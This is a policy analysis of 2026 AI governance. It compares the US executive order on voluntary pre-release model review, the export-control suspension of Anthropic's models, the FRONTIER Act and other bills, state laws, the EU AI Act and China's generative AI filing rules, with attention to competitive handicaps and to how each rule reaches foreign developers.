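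But a voluntary review handicaps the laboratories that take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that they ship later than those that don't. If Anthropic had submitted a model for 90 days and xAI had not, Anthropic would have lost ground to xAI. Officials ruled out a compulsory review to avoid a handicap against China, but it would have removed this difference between American companies.

### The order of 2 June

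Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, without a ceremony. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits the government's access to 30 days instead of 90 and requires agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary as well. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies the shorter access period and the Commerce Secretary's role as the two notable differences. Sean Cooksey, one of the firm's managing directors, calls the order "practically the same document".

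| Version | Participation | Government access before release | Models covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked May draft | Voluntary | Up to 90 days | Those above a classified cyber threshold |
| Order of 2 June | Voluntary | Up to 30 days | Those above a classified cyber threshold |
| August framework | Voluntary | 30 days | Closed models only, at the state of the art and with national security risks |

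Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter window, the voluntary design and the language against licensing. The May draft already had the last two, so he could only have won them earlier in the negotiations. The only demonstrable effect of the cancelled signing was to shorten the window by 60 days.

The signed order drew criticism both from people who wanted more oversight and from people who wanted less. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it did almost nothing to protect Americans. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary character a fiction that would give officials more ways to control AI. Anthropic, by contrast, called the order an important step for American leadership.

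OpenAI wanted stricter rules than the government did. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a mandatory review without a veto, which OpenAI proposed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published the day Trump signed the order. Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. The lack of a veto fits Sam Altman's opposition to prior approval the year before.

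The proposal also partly addresses rivals who would ignore an American review. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and to stop buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. The ban would apply wherever the developer is based, so a Chinese company that skipped the review would lose those federal customers but could still sell to private ones.

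OpenAI may have had commercial reasons too. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that mandatory reviews favour large, well-funded companies and could restrict cheap Chinese open models or shut them out. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that a mandatory review places little burden on companies, though this doesn't make the proposal a bad one. OpenAI later went further in *AI policy window*, asking Congress for mandatory national requirements and putting meeting safety standards ahead of capability growth where the two conflict.

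### The August framework and open models

The order left the details to a framework, which officials presented to the companies on 4 August. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people who attended the briefings said that it covers only closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk, and it states that it does not restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the companies they might later extend it to open-weight models.

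The exemption had more to do with American open models than with China. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He also said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued through an open-weight alliance that open models widen competition and improve cyber defence. Amodei had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

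Critics said the exemption would help Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, expects Chinese open-source companies to get a "boost". Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replies that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models, and that officials are still negotiating separate restrictions on their use.

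Hoefer has the stronger argument about Chinese developers. They had no reason to volunteer for an American review, so they would gain from the delay to closed American models whether or not the framework covered open ones.

The exemption matters more for competition between American companies. If two of them finish equally capable models, and one sells access to its model while the other lets anyone download it, only the first is a candidate for the 30-day review. Yet the second can't withdraw its model if something goes wrong. This gives a developer in a hurry a reason to publish its parameters. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a possible opposite effect, in which customers prefer closed models because they look government-approved. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

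### The size of the handicap

A week after the signing, Sacks said the United States led China by six to nine months and that every month counts, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports. On his figures, a 90-day wait would use up between a third and a half of the leader's head start with customers, and a 30-day wait between a ninth and a sixth. Neither wait would shorten the laboratory lead if engineers kept working.

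Sacks wrote that shortening the window from 90 to 30 days lets companies take part "without delaying new model releases", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He also said that officials had agreed to cover only models with a large jump in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not routine updates. His claim about delays is plausible if the government's tests overlap with the company's own. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to some testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before the order, so part of the wait was not new.

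Three details make the real delay longer than Sacks suggests:

- The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order puts no limit on how long the partners have it before the public does.
- Officials encouraged companies in August to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves less room for overlap.
- During the review, the framework limits employees' access to the model. Fortune takes this to mean, possibly, the developer's own staff. If so, the review would slow development as well as sales.

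The number of reviewers could matter as much as the length of the review window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, counted six model releases in one three-month period. If all six needed review and each took the full window, the government would be reviewing about six models at a time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of safety rules at 1 to 2 percent of a large company's training budget. A company with 2 percent less computing power would make up the shortfall in about five days if its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes. Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage, but the delay would be the same if the rival had half of the company's chips instead of a tenth. So testing costs alone can't explain the fear that rules would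 give China the lead.

The best reply to Alexander is that critics fear the power to hold a model back more than the cost of testing it. His estimate counts delay as an expense, but a percentage of a training budget can't represent a delay that lasts until an official decides. It also leaves out the stricter rules that Sacks expected a voluntary scheme to become. The estimate is a reasonable guide to a review that ends on schedule, but a poor guide if officials can prolong the review as they choose.

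In attacking the "Regulation Sacrifice," Gilad Abiri disputes the premises behind the fear, starting with the belief that a lead lasts. That belief looked weaker still in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K3 and investors lost some of their confidence in the American lead, according to The Straits Times. But even a temporary lead can be useful. If a Chinese equivalent of Mythos is six to nine months away, American companies have that long to use Mythos to repair their systems. A 90-day wait would leave companies outside the trusted group three to six months, and a 30-day wait five to eight. This is a good argument for a short review and a large group of partners, but a weaker one for immediate release, which would give attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

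Abiri also disputes the belief that regulation slows innovation a lot, and Sacks conceded that point for this order in his statement about the 30 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the review but acknowledge that the "compounding cost" of slower development might outweigh the security gained from early access. That cost compounds only if the review slows work on later models, so the limit on employees' access is the most important part of the framework to monitor.

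Abiri also denies that speed makes a country safer. The strongest reason to disagree comes from Gan's two-country model, in which more than half the danger remaining under the best steady slowdown came from a follower that kept racing. But that result is about slowing research for years, so it barely applies to an order that delays some releases by a month for companies that volunteer.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

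On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two strongest models. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reports that the directive required the company to immediately cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need controls that establish each user's nationality.

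The order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent the export controls. The clause limits only what its own section authorises, and another section preserves agencies' powers under existing law. The export controls came closer to an approval rule than anything in the order, because Anthropic could not resume serving its customers until officials agreed.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The suspension had lasted 19 days, less than the order's review window. It probably did more harm per day than a review would, because it took away a product that customers may already have relied on, while a review delays a new one. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

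Fable 5 had also changed when it returned. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes that it would now fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. Subscribers complained that they would soon be able to spend only half their usage credits on Fable 5, and Anthropic extended full access for paying customers to 12 July. These facts show that the suspension inconvenienced customers, but not how many of them moved to a rival or how much revenue Anthropic lost.

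Lost sales would be the most direct measure of the handicap, but even good figures would be hard to interpret because OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was also restricted for part of the same period. Gao reports that in late June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials vetted the partners one by one.

The government had treated the two companies less evenly in the spring. According to Kahn, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. It didn't apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, although OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute had both found that model almost as capable as Mythos. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. A common rule is most useful against this kind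 of handicap, which comes from officials singling out a company and has nothing to do with China.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that dropping the order would leave officials to set terms case by case through back channels. The order went ahead, but officials still set terms that way. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking how it judged models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the scheme is voluntary in name, but a company cannot in practice refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. If she is right, American developers already need something close to approval, without published criteria that apply equally to all of them.

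## Whom the FRONTIER Act, state laws and the EU AI Act bind

A statute could publish its criteria and apply them to every company of the same kind, which the White House framework doesn't do. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, and three senators have been negotiating another. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

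These measures require disclosure or audits rather than prior approval, though some let an official or a court stop a model that looks dangerous. The usual handicap is therefore the cost of compliance, and a developer has to wait only if an official or a court steps in. Their definitions of who is covered still matter, because a legislature that later wanted an approval rule would probably apply it to the same companies.

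### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from computing power. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer if it operates "in interstate or foreign commerce". Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months and together with affiliated companies:

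- A frontier developer of any size must publish a report on each new model by the day of release, and must tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, report every three months on risks from its internal use of models, and register with the department.
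- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which judges at least every six months whether the company's precautions are adequate.

A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without registering, but registration differs from a licence because the bill gives officials no grounds for turning a filing down. The company only files details of its owners, offices and contacts and pays a fee. The release report does not cause a delay either, because the developer may publish it at the moment of release.

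The sponsors wanted to spare small firms. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's tiers do help, because only the top tier must hire a licensed assessor, which is probably the most expensive requirement. If Scott Alexander's figure of $25 million for outside testing were an annual cost, three years of it would equal 0.75 percent of the minimum AI spending of a very large developer, but 7.5 percent of the minimum for a large one.

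The June draft would have covered fewer companies than the July bill. It applied to a frontier developer only if its revenue had passed $50 million in the previous calendar year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A foreign laboratory with a powerful model and hardly any sales would have had no duties under the draft, but it falls into the lowest tier under the July bill.

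The Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the scheme could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller companies from a regulator who wants to extend the rule to them. But as training methods improve, a company can reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a model as dangerous as today's could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring it under the rule.

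### Who could stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control. The procedure is short:

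1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
4. The Secretary can replace it with a final order that lasts 90 days, and can renew that order on fresh findings.
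5. Only once there is a final order can the company challenge either order in court, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional.

A company could therefore lose 45 days before a judge reviewed the reasons, and 135 days even if the order were never renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) notes that the Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed.

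This power reaches every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier. But each order names one company, so a firm ordered to stop development for 135 days would fall 135 days behind an equally fast American rival. Enforcing a common disclosure rule can thus handicap one domestic company against another. The bill limits this unfairness by requiring written findings and letting courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Judges often treat unexplained differences between similar cases as arbitrary.

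The bill would also have changed the government's options in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure, and a company could sue if they used any other route. An export directive issued for another reason, such as keeping technology from a rival state, might still be lawful.

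### Anthropic's proposals and the Senate draft

Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, proposed covering developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A state-backed or investor-funded foreign laboratory that spends billions while earning little would meet this financial test on spending alone, whereas the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require both revenue and spending.

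The framework offers legislators several ways to block a model. Under one, an agency could bar a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluation that found serious danger. That would come close to an approval rule for a company already in breach. The framework also lists a safeguard that would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, which responds to the complaint that officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently in the spring.

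The draft bill that Politico published in October is narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department could suspend one. The danger would have to be imminent, meet the same 50-person or $1 billion threshold, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill reflected the June framework. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would require safety frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower protections.

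In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer. Hashim also reports that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, the rule would formally bind all companies but be cheaper and easier to meet for those that shop around. Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that governments rate evaluators and assign some of them at random.

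Bullock also called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. As for the competitive handicap, the draft gives developers more certainty because a stop would need a judge's agreement. That requirement also makes dangerous models harder to stop, which is what the draft's critics dislike. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic then told lawmakers the bill's wording on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. In the principles he published in November, Amodei asked for more, including power to block training.

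The Senate draft goes further than Anthropic's bill did, at least in outline. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty to design AI products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the tests.

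The bill would reportedly apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the final text defined "most advanced" relative to the best current model, a competitor that stayed six months behind would not be covered, however capable its models became. A fixed capability threshold would cover that competitor once its models reached it.

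### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the FRONTIER Act. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and report on the risks of internal use. No official can stop a release, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

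New York's RAISE Act has changed a great deal since the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, a critical post on a technology-industry site, the June version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and forbade a release if the developer could not prevent unreasonable risks. Even that version did not require approval, because the developer judged the risks and the attorney general could act only afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* describes both states as using computing power and revenue to separate large developers from small ones.

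The bill first introduced in New York counted any model made by distilling a frontier model as a frontier model itself, according to the text on the New York State Senate's website. This might have mattered more to foreign competitors than any revenue threshold, because a developer that trained cheaply on an American system's outputs would have come under the law even with little computing power of its own. Such a clause is hard to enforce, because the regulator has to prove where the training data came from. The FRONTIER Act mentions distillation only in its provisions on emergency orders. An order extends to later models trained on a suspended model's outputs, but it binds only the suspended company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so an independent rival that copied the model could continue.

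Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would override Illinois' SB 315 as well as the other two state laws. The override covers rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so SB 315 is presumably also a disclosure and audit law.

Critics disagree about whether these laws bind the right people. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the New York and California laws bind only model developers, while SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered suppliers of computing power and auditors. Martin Ebers, in the Disruptive Competition Project's post, thinks that companies that modify or deploy models should share the burden because they can see the risks of a particular use. His point is stronger for open-weight models, whose original developers may never learn who is using them. If the developer is also abroad, the modifier may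 be the only party a regulator can reach.

### The European rules

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Supplying a model free of charge counts if done in the course of commercial activity, and the act's preamble lists direct downloads as one way of placing a model on the market. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

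The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but does not have to ask its permission. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply regardless of revenue, so a small company with a large model has the same duties as Google.

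Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but they lose this exemption if their models exceed the systemic-risk threshold. The EU AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble also excludes some purely internal uses. The FRONTIER Act is stricter on internal use, because it makes large developers report on it and lets the Secretary suspend it.

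Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, examine a model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. After only a few months of enforcement, it is too early to tell how often the Commission will order a model withdrawn.

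The table compares the texts whose thresholds are clearest. "Here" means in the territory of whoever made the rule.

| Law or proposal | Foreign developer selling here | Foreign developer not selling here | Open-weight models | Developers below the threshold | Research or internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act: disclosure and audits, with emergency orders | Yes | No, if nobody here uses the model | Yes | None below 10²⁶ operations; above it, small firms have basic duties | Yes, including internal use |
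| Anthropic's June framework: disclosure and audits, with options for blocking | Yes, if Congress follows the general wording | Not specified | Yes | None | Internal use counts in risk reports |
| California's SB 53: disclosure | Yes | Out of reach in practice | Yes | None below 10²⁶ operations; above it, small firms have basic duties | Large firms report on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act: disclosure | Yes, if New Yorkers can use the model | No | Yes | Lighter duties or none | The 2025 version exempted academic research at universities |
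| EU AI Act: disclosure and evaluation, with power to withdraw | Yes | No | Yes, with lighter duties up to 10²⁵ operations | Lighter duties up to 10²⁵ operations | Mostly outside until the model reaches the market |

### How a rule on sales reaches a foreign company

The second and third columns differ because each legislature has tied its rule to something that happens on its own territory. New York's 2025 version covered models developed in the state and any model a developer made available to its residents. Such a rule binds a company in Hangzhou that sells access to a New Yorker just as it binds a company in San Francisco. The EU AI Act likewise applies when a developer places a model on the EU market.

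The FRONTIER Act uses the constitutional language of commerce. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits both a paid service and a downloadable file. It lists releasing a model's parameters as an example of a substantial change that may need a new risk assessment. The registration form has separate fields for the developer's principal place of business and any offices in the United States, which suggests that the drafters expected some foreign companies to register.

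An American and a Chinese company that both sell in New York must therefore both publish safety reports. But because the reports are public, an American company with customers in New York in effect follows the rule everywhere, while a Chinese company that avoids New York does not. This burden is small for a disclosure rule.

Free downloads are harder to cover, especially under the FRONTIER Act, which neither requires foreign developers to appoint an American representative nor bans the use of models from developers that ignore the Act.

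### A Chinese company that gives its model away

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes its parameters online. Over the past three years, it has spent $1.2 billion a year on AI but earned only $40 million in total. It has no American office and sells nothing to Americans, though many of them download the model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the analysis runs as follows:

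1. The model passes 10²⁶ operations and Americans use it, so it is probably a frontier model.
2. The company must operate in interstate or foreign commerce. Offering a free file to Americans may be enough, but the company could dispute this.
3. Its revenue is below $50 million, so it stays in the lowest tier although it has spent $3.6 billion. It needs no safety framework, auditor or registration.
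4. It must still publish a release report and report serious incidents, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it.
5. If it ignores all this, fines can run to $1 million a day, but it has no American property to seize.

The spending test may be even weaker, because it counts only money paid "in interstate or foreign commerce". American lawyers usually take foreign commerce to mean trade between the United States and other countries, so a company that pays Chinese engineers and rents Chinese data centres could argue that almost none of its spending counts. If a court agreed, even a Chinese laboratory with high revenue would stay out of the upper tiers. The sponsors could close this gap by counting worldwide spending.

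California's and New York's laws would treat the company much as the FRONTIER Act does. Its revenue is far below California's threshold, so it would owe a release report and incident reports there but no safety framework. Anthropic's June framework would cover the company in full because it spends more than $1 billion a year. That framework would also scale penalties with global revenue, so this company's would be small.

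The EU has the strongest claim to regulate the company. Free publication can count as placing a model on the market, the model was trained with far more than 10²⁵ operations, and low revenue does not exempt the company. It would have to evaluate the model and appoint a representative in the Union. Fines could reach €15 million, since that is more than 3 percent of the company's yearly turnover (about $400,000). A fine would be difficult to collect if the company kept no assets in Europe.

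If the Chinese company explicitly excluded the EU from its licence and a European firm built the model into a product there anyway, the Commission's 2025 guidelines would treat the European firm as the model's provider, so the duties would fall on a company the regulator can reach. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent rule. An American firm that only hosts the model isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model. An emergency order could bind the host only if the host knew of the order and was acting together with the Chinese company.

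If the model in the example had been trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it would fall outside the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 but remain within the European rules and Anthropic's thresholds. If its developer had Alibaba's revenue, which exceeds $100 billion a year from shopping, cloud computing and other businesses, the developer would meet every revenue threshold. The American thresholds therefore separate Chinese developers by their parent companies' revenue, which has little to do with how dangerous their models are.

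An American company with the same model and a large business would pay for audits that the Chinese company avoids. This handicap is small, at 0.75 percent of spending, but it would be much larger if Congress later based a 90-day approval rule on these definitions. The Chinese company could publish without waiting, so American customers would have a strong foreign model while officials were still examining the domestic one.

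### Does a large market export its rules?

Supporters of rules on sales point to what Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the Brussels effect. If a market is too valuable for a foreign company to leave, and a separate product for it is too expensive to make, the company will follow that market's strictest rule everywhere. The rule then applies in practice worldwide, and the regulated market's own companies lose nothing by it.

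Some of this applies to AI. A developer trains a model once for all its customers, so evaluating its safety or protecting it against theft to meet European rules benefits customers elsewhere too. Companies have also signed the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers meet the act's requirements. By August the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty.

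Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still binds it as long as it offers models in Europe. Signing is therefore weak evidence that Europe's rules attract companies. It shows that most large American developers preferred a known method of compliance to arguing with the regulator. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, which fits the idea that a rule on sales influences a company roughly in proportion to what it earns in that market.

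The opposing argument is that companies leave the EU market or enter it late, and several have. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it from the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator had raised questions. Apple brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in late February 2025, more than two months after its American launch. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable, and it wrote the exclusion into their licence.

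These cases are weaker evidence about the AI Act than they seem. All of them began before its duties for general-purpose models applied, and where a company or regulator gave a specific legal reason, it was privacy or competition law. A company may also delay a release because of translation or a shortage of computing power and blame the regulator. The cases do show that a developer can withhold a release from one region at little cost, whereas training a separate model for each region would cost more. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules about how a company builds and tests a model than for rules about when the company may sell it.

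A regional delay also harms the developer less than the word "handicap" suggests. Google's engineers kept working on Bard while Europeans waited for it, and the company lost two months of European use while ChatGPT was already available there. The delay mostly hurt European customers. An approval rule for European sales would probably also make some products arrive late in Europe without causing American companies to fall behind in research.

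The Brussels effect works on companies that need customers in the regulated market. A laboratory that gives its model away for prestige, or with government support, has little to lose by ignoring that market's rules. The effect is therefore weakest where the handicap objection is strongest, and the two sides are mostly right about different companies. Brussels can influence OpenAI and Google, but it has much less influence over the company in the example above.

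### The American bills after the elections

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

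The Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In June, Axios had expected a Democratic House to prefer the party's own framework to Trahan's bipartisan bill (*Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Trahan is instead rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet accepted the changes.

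The largest change is to the override of state laws. The July bill would replace the states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with one national standard, while Trahan's new version would override only the weaker state laws. In June, more than 200 state legislators from both parties had asked Congress to drop the override. The choice matters less for competition between American companies than it seems, because a state rule on sales binds every company that sells in that state. Smaller developers would be hit hardest by the cost of following several different rules, unless the states copied one another's thresholds.

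The new version would also require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. This would bring the rule closer to the work that determines who leads in AI. Disclosure wouldn't slow that work much, but an emergency order based on what a developer disclosed could.

Other members of Congress want stronger powers:

- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days ahead, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. As described, this would be a compulsory review without a veto, and it would end the advantage that American companies now gain by declining to take part.
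- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

The Sanders and Casar bill is the most restrictive of these. It would bar American developers from continuing until the agency existed, but presumably not foreign laboratories that sell nothing in the United States. This would produce the kind of gap that Gan's model describes, in which a leader stops while a follower keeps going.

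Democrats can't pass any of these alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. If Trump vetoed one, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. He has opposed slowing AI down, though he has not had to decide on a bill that does not affect release dates. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and any of them could adopt rules on the sale of AI models. Those rules would apply to foreign companies that sell there, but the same problem would arise with models released as free downloads.

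## China's own approval of generative AI services

China has required companies to clear public AI services with officials since August 2023, although American politicians usually treat Chinese developers as competitors not bound by such rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures extended an existing system. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023), which required providers with influence over public opinion to file their algorithms with the regulator.

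The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text in AGORA) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must file if their services have "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Regulators interpret this to cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

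The final measures were milder than the April 2023 draft. The agencies dropped a requirement that providers make users register their real identities, according to the Library of Congress (2023). They also added an explicit exemption for research, development and use that involves no service to the Chinese public.

Chinese law calls the procedure a filing, but in practice it is an approval rule. Officials can withhold the filing number until the service satisfies them, and the provider can't lawfully open the service to the public without one. The same rule applies to everyone who serves the Chinese public.

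### What officials test

Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide, describes two procedures. A company that offers its own model must file it, while a company that only connects its app to a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter registration with the local office of the CAC. The lighter registration is normally still enough if the company writes special prompts or connects the model to its own documents. Substantial retraining can require a full filing, but regulators have published no figure for how much.

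A full filing works roughly like this:

1. The company tests its service against a technical standard and describes the model's origin, training data, abilities and safeguards.
2. The provincial office of the CAC checks the file, and officials may question the model themselves.
3. The CAC's national office makes the final decision.
4. The company receives a filing number, which it must display to users with the model's name.

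A national standards committee published the technical standard in February 2024. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, the rights of individuals and reliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover the whole list, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of legitimate ones. Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent of these must be acceptable.

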